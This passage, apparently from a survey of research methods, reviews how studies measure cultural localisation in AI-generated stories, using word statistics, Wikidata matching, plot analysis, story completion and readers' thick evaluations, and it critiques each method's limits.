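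The weak correlation might mean that national values hardly affect the texts, or the similarity measure may have missed an effect. Bhatt and Diaz used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the words and short sequences of words two texts share. "Lan obeyed her mother" and "Amina did as her parents asked" express much the same value but share only the word "her", while "Lan obeyed her mother" and "Lan defied her mother" share three of their four words and express opposite values. Bhatt and Diaz also didn't compare the results with human-written texts. Perhaps children's books from countries with similar values don't share much wording either, and if so, a correlation near 0 wouldn't be a failing in a model.

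Bhatt and Diaz tried software that compares meanings instead of words, but dropped it, partly because it replaced many local words with a placeholder for unknown words. It also gave nearly the same result for texts that readers could easily tell apart, perhaps because terms from different cultures, such as the names of two countries' parliaments, can mean much the same thing.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) looked for values directly. It collected morals that people and models drew from the same stories, then had GPT-4o and Gemini mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%. By both judges' marking, the models' morals fitted the list better than people's did, a difference that word overlap could not detect. But the percentages, especially for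 the human morals, depend heavily on which model does the marking.

### Finding a country's distinctive words

To see which words made the difference, Bhatt and Diaz put all the texts for each nationality into one file and ranked the words in it by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This weighting favours words that are frequent in one file and absent from most of the others. In its basic form, the score of word w for country c is

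score(w, c) = count of w in c's file × ln(N / number of files containing w)

where N is the number of files, here 193. A word that appears in 20 files has a weight of ln(193/20) = 2.27, and a word that appears in all of them has a weight of ln(1) = 0. Some software adds a constant so that the weight never quite reaches 0. The table shows how the basic formula would rank three words in an invented file of stories for Vietnamese children.

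| Word | Times in the Vietnam file | Files containing it | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan | 30 | 2 | 4.57 | 137 |
| lotus | 40 | 20 | 2.27 | 91 |
| village | 150 | 193 | 0 | 0 |

The lists contained many names and some institutions. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children stood out for "raj", "priya", "peacock" and "temple". Its explanations of politics for Indians stood out for "lok" and "sabha", from the names of the houses of parliament, and "bjp", a political party. The words for Canada included "maple" and "moose". Under politics, the top words for China included "royalty", "prosperous" and "accomplish" but no Chinese institution, and the lists for scientific topics contained little of interest. Bhatt and Diaz noticed that the names were typical of each country's ethnic majority.

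TF-IDF can show that stories differ but not how much they have in common. If every country's stories take place in a village, "village" gets a weight of 0 and disappears from all 193 lists, although the shared setting may be the most important thing about the stories. TF-IDF can also hide real differences. Each country's file contains 175 stories, five on each of 35 topics. If every file uses "village" at least once, the word has a weight of 0, even if it appears in 160 of the stories for Vietnam and only two of those for France.

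### Removing the distinctive words

Two years later, Bhatt, Diaz and two other researchers studied what such lists leave out (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, distinguishes templated localisation, which inserts local names and objects into a generic story, from holistic localisation, in which the culture also shapes the plot and values. The researchers reused the earlier study's prompt for children's stories, its 193 nationalities and one of its models, GPT-3.5. They added four newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and 90 topics from research on how values differ, such as corruption and recognition at work.

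They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in one country's stories than its overall frequency would predict. Unlike the weight in TF-IDF, this score can pick up a word that appears in every country's stories but far more often in some. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which of the 193 nationalities a story was for. On GPT-4o mini's stories, its F1 score was 0.968, compared with 0.005 for guessing. F1 fell to the level of guessing when they masked each country's most distinctive words, up to 11% of the vocabulary. Across the five models, this share ranged from 9% to 17%.

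Bhatt and colleagues call this a small subset, but the percentages are shares of the distinct words in the whole collection. If the vocabulary contained 30,000 words, 11% would be 3,300 words per country. The classifier was also trained on unmasked stories, where names revealed the answer, so training did little to make it learn subtler signs. Its failure on masked stories shows that it relied on the masked words. A classifier trained on masked stories might find other differences.

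The researchers also measured the overlap in wording that remained between stories on the same topic after masking. The table shows the average proportion of four-word sequences that two GPT-4o mini stories shared.

| Version of the stories | Different countries | Same country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.61% | 2.17% | 0.74 |
| Distinctive words masked | 2.06% | 2.47% | 0.83 |
| Same number of random words masked | 0.80% | 2.24% | 0.36 |

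Masking the distinctive words made stories for different countries more alike, as one would expect if the models put local words into shared phrases. For example, the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a masked word, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. In stories for 58 of them, a child loved to play a sport, which was baseball for America, cricket for India and hockey for Canada.

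Masking random words instead lowered the similarity between countries, which Bhatt and colleagues take as support for a shared template. That support is weaker if they drew a separate set of random words for each country, because masking would then break up shared phrases. "Once upon a time" no longer matches across two countries if only one of them has "upon" masked. Stories from the same country would avoid this problem, since they would all have the same words masked. Among those stories, random masking raised similarity by only 3% for GPT-4o mini, compared with the 28% rise between countries after masking distinctive words. For Gemma 3 12B the two figures were 44% and 67%, so much of that model's rise may come from masking itself. This comparison is also rough, because a hero's name recurs throughout a story and most random words do not.

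The word "template" also suggests more copying than the researchers found. After masking, the longest run of words shared by two GPT-4o mini stories for different countries averaged 1.6% of a story's length, or about eight words in a 500-word story. Even two stories for the same country shared few phrases. The results are good evidence of stock phrases with interchangeable names, but they give no direct evidence about plots, because two stories can have the same plot in different words. Testing for shared plots requires comparing events, which Rettberg and Wigers (2025) did for 236 countries in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They found that most of the stories followed one plot.

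### Counting dishes and books in 13 languages

Both experiments used only English texts. Counting words across languages is harder because a dish can have a different name in each language. *MAKIEval* solves this with Wikidata, a database that gives each entry the same number in all languages.

The researchers asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. The prompts were in 13 languages. Some named one of 19 countries and regions, some suggested one through a typical first name, and others did neither. Each model answered each of the 1,716 prompts 500 times. That should come to about six million texts, although the paper gives a total of 85.8 million.

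GPT-4o mini then picked out the relevant items in each text and marked how specific each one was, from a particular dish such as Kung Pao chicken to a broad class such as "vegetables". A program looked up each item in Wikidata, first in the language of the prompt and then in English. If a word had several meanings, the program followed the links from each entry to broader categories, so that it matched "lemon" in a text about dinner to the fruit and not to a film. Finally, it retrieved the item's country of origin.

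*MAKIEval* calculates four metrics from these items. Suppose a model's English texts about dinner in China mention Kung Pao chicken, tiramisu and vegetables, and its Chinese texts mention Kung Pao chicken and mapo tofu.

| Metric | What it measures | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Share of items that are specific | 2/3 for the English texts |
| Diversity | Number of different items | 3 for the English texts |
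| Culture specificity | Share of items that come from the country in question | 1/3 for the English texts |
| Culture consensus | Items found in both languages, divided by all items found in either | 1/4 |

Granularity depended mainly on the language of the prompt and hardly at all on the country. Most models named more specific things in Chinese than in English or Turkish, whichever country they wrote about. This could reflect how Chinese texts usually describe things or how well the models know each language.

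The models differed widely in how many different items they named. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36.7 per setting, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 14.6. One model mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 English texts about books and the United States. Texts about a country were somewhat more diverse in its own language than in other languages (26.5 items against 23.6), but there were many exceptions.

The number of different items doesn't show how evenly a model uses them. If 499 texts mention one book and one text mentions another, the diversity is 2, the same as if each book appeared in 250 texts. Shannon entropy distinguishes these cases:

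H = −Σ_i p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of mentions that go to item i. The entropy is about 0.02 in the lopsided case and 1 in the even one. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) uses entropy to check whether variety shrinks when three models adapt English maths problems for speakers of seven other languages. It compares the people, foods and other things named in the original problems with the replacements the models chose.

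On culture specificity, Llama 3.1 8B's texts often mentioned items from a country where people speak the prompt's language, even when the prompt named no country. Naming the country usually increased the share of local items, and including a typical first name had a weaker effect. The increase was largest for English prompts, for nearly all countries and models, and *MAKIEval* infers that models are more sensitive to cultural cues in English. Similarly, in the stories that Bhagat and colleagues studied, English versions contained more culture-specific items than versions in Indian languages. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) reports a similar finding for prompts in India's regional languages. But the size of the increase may depend partly on the starting point, because a Turkish prompt that names no country already produces many Turkish items, which leaves less room for "Turkey"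 to add more.

Average culture consensus ranged from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B. The metric depends partly on the length of the lists, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model associates different items with a country in each language. If a model names 15 items in one language and 60 in another, the consensus cannot exceed 15/60 = 0.25, even if all 15 are among the 60.

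Errors in finding and matching the items affect all of these figures. One native speaker each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi checked a sample of the items that GPT-4o mini had picked out, so the check covered only four of the 13 languages. Wikidata entries, which volunteers maintain, can also be incomplete or wrong. *MAKIEval* describes such cases as rare and their effect as limited. But the gaps are unlikely to be random, since a village's festival soup seems less likely to have an entry than pizza, so the metrics may miss some of the most local details. Bhagat and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4.1 list culture-specific items one category at a time without a database, but such a list does not show where an item comes from or whether two names refer to the same thing.

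Stories also score higher on culture specificity when they mention things particular to one country. A reader in Hanoi might find a story about a local family eating rice, fish and boiled greens ordinary, but those foods aren't particular to any country. The story would score higher if the family ate phở at every meal.

### Separating cultural content from language

A newer method is meant to measure how much of the apparent cultural difference comes from language and names. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations, such as nurses and lawyers. The prompts named no country. They then used a model to search the texts for cultural markers, including places, dishes, rituals and institutions.

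Only 6.6% of the texts contained any cultural markers. Models may write about lawyers and nurses with little local detail when the language is the only hint of a culture. The search may also have missed markers, but the researchers could not tell how many, because they showed human raters only the markers it had found. The raters agreed with 80% of the decisions to include a marker.

Feng and colleagues trained a program to identify which language a marker came from. With the original markers it was right 99.1% of the time, as expected, since Chinese characters reveal the language. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when they translated the markers into English and to 55.8% when they also masked names, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Much of the signal therefore came from wording and names, but not all of it. The test used isolated markers, so it could not detect differences that emerge only over a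 whole story.

A model also rated each marker's relevance to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts on a scale from 1 to 7. Markers usually scored highest for the context of their own language. Human ratings differed from the model's by 2.09 points on average, a large gap on this scale, so the model's ratings are better suited to comparing large groups of markers than to judging individual ones.

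### Local words in the wrong place

Counting can establish whether a word or object appears, how many different ones a model uses, and whether a few of them dominate. These facts are useful, and no reader could establish them from a handful of stories. But counting can't establish whether a detail is right for its setting, and the method treats some doubtful words as signs of local adaptation. GPT-3.5's distinctive words for Nigerian children's stories include "simba", the Swahili word for lion, although Swahili is an East African language. In the stories that Bhatt and colleagues studied, the distinctive names of schools for South Korea included "hanbok", the country's traditional dress.

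A word can also be accurate but out of date. The words "wolesi" and "meshrano", from the names of the two houses of parliament, were distinctive of GPT-3.5's explanations of politics for Afghans. Neither house has sat since the Taliban took power in 2021, so a text from 2024 is wrong if it describes them as current. Counting the words doesn't distinguish such a text from one that describes the houses as history.

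A word's role in its sentence matters even more when the word may cause offence. Bhatt and colleagues compared their distinctive words with stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For GPT-4o mini, the matching words were offensive on average for 19 countries, most of them in Africa and West Asia. Syria had one of the highest averages, 3.667 on a scale up to 5, and the example given is "violent". Three people rated each stereotype, and three whole-number ratings can average 3.667, so Syria's result may rest on that single word. In a children's story, "violent" might describe a Syrian character, which would be a stereotype. It might also describe behaviour that the story condemns, or a storm, which probably would not be a stereotype.

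*ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond counting with an automatic metric that finds, rates and explains cultural errors in free text. Such a metric depends on judging whether details are right, and in *JuICE* even the best model judges missed more than half of the errors that native speakers had found. A low error count may also just mean that a story has few local details.

Methods that start from the words in the texts also cannot discover what is missing. If no wedding story mentions betel or areca, neither will appear in a list of distinctive words or in Wikidata matches. A researcher could instead start with free lists from Vietnamese families and search the stories for each item. The search might find betel in three of fifty stories. Someone who knows the custom would still have to read those three to see whether the groom's family brings the betel, and whether anyone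 in the story would mind if the family didn't.

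## Narrative analysis of generated stories

Narrative analysis is the study of what happens in a story and how it is told. Someone analysing a wedding story asks who acts, what goes wrong, how the characters resolve it, and which behaviour the ending rewards. Nobody can answer these questions from a list of distinctive words or from a model's survey answers about parental approval.

Lan leaves her office job in Hanoi for her cousin's wedding in the village where she grew up. The families have fallen out over a fish pond and want to call the wedding off. Lan finds her grandmother's recipe for sticky rice and gets everyone cooking together. The families make up, and Lan decides to stay.

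Camille leaves her office job in Paris for her cousin's wedding in the village where she grew up. The families have fallen out over an olive grove and want to call the wedding off. Camille finds her grandmother's recipe for fougasse, a flatbread, and gets everyone baking together. The families make up, and Camille decides to stay.

Suppose another story about Lan also has a village, a fish pond, sticky rice and Hanoi. This time Lan is the bride, and her parents have secretly borrowed money from the groom's uncle to pay for the feast. The uncle mentions the loan at the table. Lan pretends not to hear, and she and her husband spend two years in Hanoi paying him back.

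| | Lan at her cousin's wedding | Camille at her cousin's wedding | Lan at her own wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A young woman back from the city | A young woman back from the city | The parents, then the uncle, then the couple |
| What goes wrong | A quarrel over a pond | A quarrel over a grove | A secret debt comes out |
| How it is resolved | Everyone cooks an old family recipe | Everyone bakes an old family recipe | The couple repay the money without discussing it |
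| What the ending rewards | Coming home and reviving tradition | Coming home and reviving tradition | Saving face and paying what one owes |

A program that compares vocabulary would pair the two stories about Lan. An analyst of plots would pair Lan's visit home with Camille's.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses terms from narratology, the study of how narratives are built, to distinguish the events in the order they happen (the fabula) from the way a text presents them (the discourse). Analysts also look at whom the narrator is addressing, for example by noting which customs the narrator explains.

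Researchers need a coding scheme to compare many stories. In 1928 the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp identified 31 "functions" in Russian folktales, such as the hero leaving home or the villain's defeat, and found that they followed a fixed order. Schemes like this reflect assumptions drawn from the stories their makers read. Bhatt and colleagues cite research showing that Russian folktales and North Alaskan stories have systematically different structures. A coder who looks for a villain's defeat might overlook the events at Lan's wedding.

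### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers looked for plots in stories that GPT-4o mini wrote in January 2025. They sent it the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" fifty times, then did the same for 235 other nationalities, which gave 11,800 stories. They added the word "potential" because the model tended to summarise existing novels without it in early tests. In later tests without the word, the model usually wrote in each country's language, and they wanted English, so they kept it. Even with it, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were in those languages.

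The researchers used word counts to decide where to read closely. "Stand", for example, was far more common in the Palestinian stories than elsewhere. They diagrammed the words that followed it and found phrases like "stand together" and "stand firm". Characters in the Norwegian stories mostly stood somewhere. In the American stories, "train" was one of the five most frequent words. Twenty-three of the 50 American stories had titles beginning "The Last Train", and close reading showed that people left small towns by train while newcomers arrived by bus. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled stories for many other countries, and colleagues from several countries read stories about places they knew.

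In the plot that recurs across the stories, the protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one from the city. The community is losing its traditions, or a developer or a drought threatens it. The protagonist organises a festival or something similar, people rediscover their heritage, and the town recovers. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances until the protagonist teaches them at a festival. Protagonists in the Norwegian stories often meet a forest spirit who warns them that people and nature are out of balance. Some protagonists in the Indian stories leave to get an education, but many come back. The stories for every country contain almost no romance.

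National stereotypes appeared mainly in settings, names and symbols. Norwegian stories had fjords next to deep pine forests, which rarely occur together in Norway, and heroines called Freya, a rare name there. Twenty of the 50 were titled "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers think the model depicts most countries as outsiders see them, while the American stories may be closer to how Americans see themselves.

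Some differences between countries went beyond setting. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers with batons attack young men near an olive grove. The village responds with marches and a festival, the soldiers return, and the conflict remains unresolved. The Israeli stories have vaguer opponents, such as masked individuals who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. The two sets of stories differ in who counts as a threat, which a list of symbols would not show because olive trees are everywhere in both.

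Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the blandness comes partly from averaging over the training texts and partly from developers filtering out violence. That is plausible, but they mistake GPT-4o mini for one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models, so their details about its safety training apply to other models.

The evidence for a shared plot is strongest for the countries whose stories Rettberg read closely, which account for 200 of the 11,800 stories. The article doesn't report how many stories follow the plot, and no second reader coded them independently. The researchers say they stopped finding anything new after about ten stories from a country. But if one story in ten had a different plot, the chance of missing it in ten stories would be 0.9^10, or 35%. The researchers also had the model summarize every story in 50 words and used the summaries to classify emotions. Two coders could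 use the same summaries to estimate how common the plot is in all 236 countries.

Only one small model wrote the stories, and every prompt had the same wording. Asking for "a Norwegian story" may lead the model to write about heritage, just as naming a country leads it to clichés. The researchers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They generated 50 stories without a nationality to see what the model writes by default, but the article reports no separate findings for these. If the heroines of those stories also came home and organised festivals, the plot would be a general habit of the model; otherwise, the request for a national story would be the more likely cause.

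### The same proverb in other languages

Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026), in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, gave models the lesson and looked at what else changed. They used 414 proverbs in 15 languages. Four models with at most eight billion parameters wrote a story of 120 to 200 words from an English or Arabic proverb, then another from its counterpart in a different language. This produced 6,346 pairs of stories. The examples they print show how much could change:

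| Original proverb | Story from the original | Language of the counterpart | Story from the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More haste, less speed | Mia rushes to a job interview, forgets her CV and arrives exhausted | Italian | Samantha serves a crowded café calmly and does well |
| Ignorance is bliss | Maya learns that her company's AI system has hidden risks | Portuguese | Kaito, an artist in Tokyo, learns woodblock printing from his grandmother |
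| The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on (Arabic) | Ahmed adopts a puppy in the desert, and it later protects his caravan | German | Ahmed, a romance writer, keeps writing about unattainable love |

Mia fails in one story and Samantha succeeds in the other, but the lesson of both is to take one's time. The researchers call this reconstruction, which means keeping the lesson while changing the characters and events.

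One software measure compared the overall meaning of the two stories in each pair. Another scored the "power" of each person or thing in a story by whether its name was closer in meaning to words like "leader" and "control" or to words like "victim" and "weak". The analysis also used grammar to separate those who act (agents) from those acted upon (patients). On average, the agents' power didn't change between languages, while the patients' power fell when the proverb came from another language.

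Agency shifted in 96% and power in 69% of 500 pairs, which the researchers chose with a formula that gave extra points for such shifts. We can conclude from this only that agency shifted in at least about 480 of all 6,346 pairs, or 8%. The true share may be much higher.

The main prompt also limited the models by requiring a "culturally neutral" story that used the proverb once and ended with a one-sentence moral. These requirements help explain why the lesson survived and cultural details were scarce. Alshaalan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a freer prompt that left the genre, structure and cultural setting open. The stories in each pair then differed more for all four models. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, and some characters and things still gained power while others lost it. The researchers conclude that their results don't depend on the prompt.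 This is true of the general pattern, but the larger differences suggest that the first prompt had made the stories artificially similar. The freer prompt also still supplied a proverb, so the experiment can't show which lesson a model would write without one.

The experiment also does not show that culture caused the changes. A Portuguese proverb led to a story about an artist in Tokyo, and the hero of the story from the German proverb is still called Ahmed. Each model wrote one story per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and with this method even a small change of wording can lead to a very different story. A comparison with two English versions of the same proverb would show how much stories change when only the wording does. No native speakers judged whether the Italian proverb had produced a more Italian story.

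### Whether culture changes the plot

The two studies differ in how much the plot changed, but in both something general stayed the same. When Rettberg and Wigers changed the nationality, mostly the setting changed, and the stories kept the same plot and the value of tradition, which the model had supplied. When Alshaalan and colleagues changed the language of a proverb, the events changed but the lesson, which the researchers had supplied, did not. The differences in plot don't clearly follow from how people in the country live or tell stories in either study. The Palestinian stories come closest, because the army's presence shapes what the characters can do.

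Whether two stories have the same plot also depends on how abstractly one describes it. Bhatt and colleagues wrote two stories about honesty to illustrate how a culture can shape a whole narrative. In Pittsburgh, Mark notices that a cashier has given him five dollars too much and goes back. In Mumbai, Biren finds a passenger's bag in his auto-rickshaw after a slow ride through traffic, and turns round although he is tired and almost home. The events differ, and Biren's story depends on his work and his city, but in both stories someone finds another person's property and returns it. A coder using categories as broad as Propp's would call this the same plot, so researchers need to set the level of detail before they count matches.

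### Story completion

Asking for "a Norwegian story" tells the model what the story should represent. In story completion, a less direct method, researchers write the opening of a story, ask people to continue it, and study the assumptions they use to fill the gaps.

In *Story completion*, Clarke, Braun and colleagues trace the method to psychological tests in which an ambiguous picture or inkblot was supposed to bring out hidden feelings. In 1995 the British psychologists Celia Kitzinger and Deborah Powell proposed another way to read the results, as evidence of the ideas available in a society for understanding a situation. In one version of their story opening, John and Claire "have been going out for over a year" when John realises that Claire is "seeing someone else". In the other version, Claire realises that John is.

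Neither version specifies whether the couple are sleeping together or whether anyone has been unfaithful. All the participants assumed a sexual relationship, and 90% took "seeing someone else" to mean infidelity. Love, trust or honesty came up in 70% of the stories by women and 8% of those by men.

The opening needs enough detail to set up the situation but must leave the important matters undecided. Researchers choose names carefully, because a name can suggest class or ethnicity. They say how long the story should be and perhaps what period it should cover. Because they can't clarify the task later, they first test it on a few people. Published studies have collected between 13 and 570 stories per opening.

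Most researchers use thematic analysis, in which they label passages in the stories and group the labels into themes. They can also draw a story map, which shows how the stories unfold. In the stories from one student project, a young woman tells her parents that she isn't heterosexual. The parents are shocked at first and then react either well or badly. The stories in which they react well all end well, while the others have good, bad or unclear endings.

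To run this on a model, a researcher might ask it to continue a story that begins, "Lan and Minh have told their parents that they want to get married. That evening, Lan's mother knocks on her door." These sentences leave open whether the parents approve, who will pay for the wedding, and whether Lan still lives at home. In a second version Minh's mother knocks on his door, and in a third the couple are Claire and Thomas. The model would continue each version perhaps sixty times, in a new conversation each time, in English and in Vietnamese, and no prompt would name a country.

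Two coders would replace the names with neutral labels, develop codes on part of the collection (such as "mother asks about his family" or "mother tells her to follow her heart"), and apply them separately to the rest. They could then record what the mother says, what Lan does, and how the story ends. If Claire's mother usually asks whether she is happy and Lan's mother usually forbids the match, the plots differ because of the names alone.

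Nobody appears to have published a study that uses the full method to examine a language model's cultural assumptions. *Using large language models for narrative analysis* has models analyse stories that people completed. In *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations* (2025), five models continue short openings, but the researchers study whether threads of meaning carry on from the opening.

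### Stories that people wrote to the same prompt

The closest application is *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), which used two versions of a story opening. In both, a human creates an artificial human, and then either the creator or another human falls in love with it. In 2019, before chatbots could have helped them, 250 Americans each continued one version. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 continuations.

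All the people and models made the artificial human a product of science or technology. None chose a sculptor, as the Roman poet Ovid did in the myth of Pygmalion, on which the opening is based. Someone who read only the models' stories might have taken this for a bias of the models. Violence, society's disapproval and loneliness were among the themes that appeared only in the human stories, with loneliness featuring in 25 of them. If the models had written about loneliness equally often, the chance of finding none in 80 stories would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,500. The models' stories were also more progressive about gender and sexuality than the human ones. According to Pohl, who described the study for the University of California, the models repeatedly told much the same story with slight changes. The human writers were all Americans whose first language was English, so the comparison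 doesn't show how people elsewhere would have continued the story.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) makes a broader comparison with newer models. The study took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs post short stories, and used human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers were unlikely to have copied. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt. Judges then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

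In 28 comparisons, people in India and Nigeria judged whether a model's story was closer to a different model's story or to a person's. They chose the other model's story 91% of the time. For the full set, the researchers used GPT-5 to extract themes, actions and outcomes, and software to compare them. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When the story being matched was by a person, a model's story was closer to it than another person's story 69% of the time.

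Human stories resemble machine stories more than they resemble each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel think this is because the strongest models write something like an average story, so their stories are close to many human ones but less varied. Showing the models all the earlier stories and telling them to write something as different as possible barely helped.

Comparing two stories by the same model with two stories by different people is unfair to the model, because one person's stories might also be alike. The comparisons between different models avoid this problem and still show the uniformity. The human stories had also received at least 100 votes each, so they may be more original than what most people would write.

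Comparison with human-written stories can also overturn a criticism. Rettberg and Wigers complain that the stories they generated with GPT-4o mini contain no character development. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which covers models of eight sizes, finds that characters in machine-written stories are more likely to change than those in human-written ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, so GPT-4o mini's characters may still be static, but a reader can't assume that characters in human-written stories usually develop.

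Other human texts are weaker substitutes when their authors weren't answering the same prompt. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories by five recent models with 10,272 published stories, but a model inferred the prompts from the published stories afterwards. The published writers had no prompts to follow, which could make their stories look more varied. *StoryScope* describes stories using 304 narrative features. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) compares its values for such features with the author's own coding, and also tests a method for identifying which features are relevant to each prompt.

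*Which India Survives Translation?* compares 54 texts by Claude and Gemini with translated passages from a Rajasthani epic, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. The models' texts were closer in meaning to the tradition named in the prompt than to the other two, though some of that closeness may come from repeated names such as Pabuji, the hero of the epic. Similarity to the Rajasthani passages fell from 0.73 with English prompts to 0.47 with Hindi ones. This may not mean the Hindi stories were worse, because the passages were in English and the software that measured similarity was built mainly for English.

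Rettberg and Wigers point out that in Norway's best-known folktales, Askeladden leaves home, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. This is a good reason to doubt that the model's plot is typically Norwegian, although the people who told those tales were not asked for "a potential Norwegian story". Human writers working to a formula can also be repetitive. In a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films by the American company Hallmark, 40% had a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up.

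None of these comparisons both varies the nationality in the prompt and gives the same prompts to people from those countries. A researcher could ask fifty people in Norway and fifty in Ghana for a story from their own country, using the same prompt the model received. If 45 of the model's 50 Ghanaian stories ended with a revived tradition and only ten of the human ones did, the plot would come from the model rather than the prompt. If 40 of the human stories ended that way, the prompt would explain most of the pattern. The coders would still have to agree on which endings count as the same, and readers in Ghana may see a great difference between a festival that the elders call and one that a young woman back from the city organises for them.

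## Thick description and readers from the culture described

Thick description is an account of an action that includes what it means to the people involved. A festival that the elders call and one that a young woman from the city organises may have the same drums, dances and food, so an observer who records only what people do would describe both in the same words. Readers in Ghana might notice that the young woman has taken over a decision that wasn't hers, or that the elders are humouring her. Researchers who want a thick description of a generated story have to ask people who know the culture.

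### Twitches, winks and sheep

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained thick description with the example of three boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, another is winking to share a secret with a friend, and the third is making fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description includes only that movement. To recognise the wink, an observer has to know that closing one eye can be a secret signal and that this boy means it as one.

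The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, made thick description the task of ethnography, the close study of how a people lives. An example from his field notes concerns Cohen, a Jewish trader in Morocco in 1912, soon after the French arrived. Men from a Berber tribe robbed Cohen and killed two visitors. With a sheikh, his partner in a trade pact, Cohen seized the tribe's sheep, and after long talks the tribe let Cohen pick 500 as compensation. When he came home with them, the French accused him of spying, imprisoned him and took the sheep. For Cohen and the Berbers, the sheep settled a debt under the pact, but the French had banned such pacts and suspected him of working with rebels.

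Generated stories can go wrong in a similar way. In one story that Bhagat and colleagues showed to Indian readers, a woman puts on a mundavalya, which the text correctly calls traditional Maharashtrian jewellery. But she is a wedding guest, and a reader pointed out that only the bride and groom wear one. A program that matches words to regions would count the mundavalya as a good local detail.

A story can include the right objects and still leave out the consequences of what a character does with them. Suppose the groom's family brings betel and areca to Lan's house, and her mother leaves the tray by the door and talks about the weather. Some readers in Vietnam might take this as a refusal, but nothing later in the story reflects one.

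### Five kinds of objection to a picture

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied how people judge AI-generated images, rather than texts, that depict their own culture. Local research partners helped them recruit 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts about places and events they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the resulting pictures individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that participants could define it themselves.

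The participants' objections fell into five dimensions. The last column of the table adds a similar fault in a wedding story.

| Dimension | Objection to the pictures | Similar fault in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, looks wrong | Hanoi lies by the sea |
| Missingness | Sri Lanka has no beaches, post offices or railway stations | Nobody brings betel and areca |
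| Specificity | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan look Arab | A Cham family follows Kinh customs |
| Coherence | Women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest | A guest dresses as the bride |
| Connotation | All the Pakistani men have beards | Every family lives beside a lotus pond |

Each dimension needs different evidence. Anyone can check whether a picture of the Lotus Tower is correct by comparing it with a photograph. Missing features are harder to establish, because no single picture of Sri Lanka can include everything residents expect. Researchers need a list of those expectations and a large set of pictures to check against it.

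Connotation can also depend on the whole set of pictures. A participant in Pakistan complained that "everyone has beards in these photos". Nothing is wrong with a picture of one bearded man, so all of the pictures might have passed if researchers had scored each one separately.

Judging coherence requires knowledge that people may be unable to state in advance. A participant in India objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Few people would think to include a rule against this in a questionnaire. Other participants could only say that a picture had "a vibe". Qadri and colleagues therefore recommend using simple checks against reality to find incorrectness and discussing the other dimensions with residents, but they say that researchers still need to test this division.

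They also leave open how their approach should change for text. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that most of the dimensions also apply to text. Nineteen members of five African communities judged 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. They marked 9,386 passages of text and 9,419 parts of pictures that had influenced their judgement, for better or worse. The faults they found included omissions, breaches of social norms and stereotypes, which can all occur in text without pictures. Familiar names and dishes made a story convincing only if they suited the situation.

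Text and pictures still differ in ways that affect the measurements. A picture of a man's face has to show whether he has a beard, while a story can leave this open. It is also harder to say what is missing from a story, since any story leaves out nearly everything. But a text can state what a custom means and get it wrong, as in the story that treated a complex kolam as a sign that a woman was educated.

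### How readers' comments became categories

Bhagat and colleagues also began with open discussion, but they used the results to build categories they could count. They recruited nine people for three focus groups and 15 for individual surveys, all through one academic institution in India. GPT-4 wrote English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the participants' home regions. The participants highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why.

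Three researchers then separately open-coded the survey comments, which means they gave each problem a short label, or code, without starting from a fixed list. The first author also coded the focus group transcripts. The researchers grouped 18 codes into seven categories in weekly meetings, and one of them reread all the material to check for further kinds of error.

Three of the categories show how much the objections differ:

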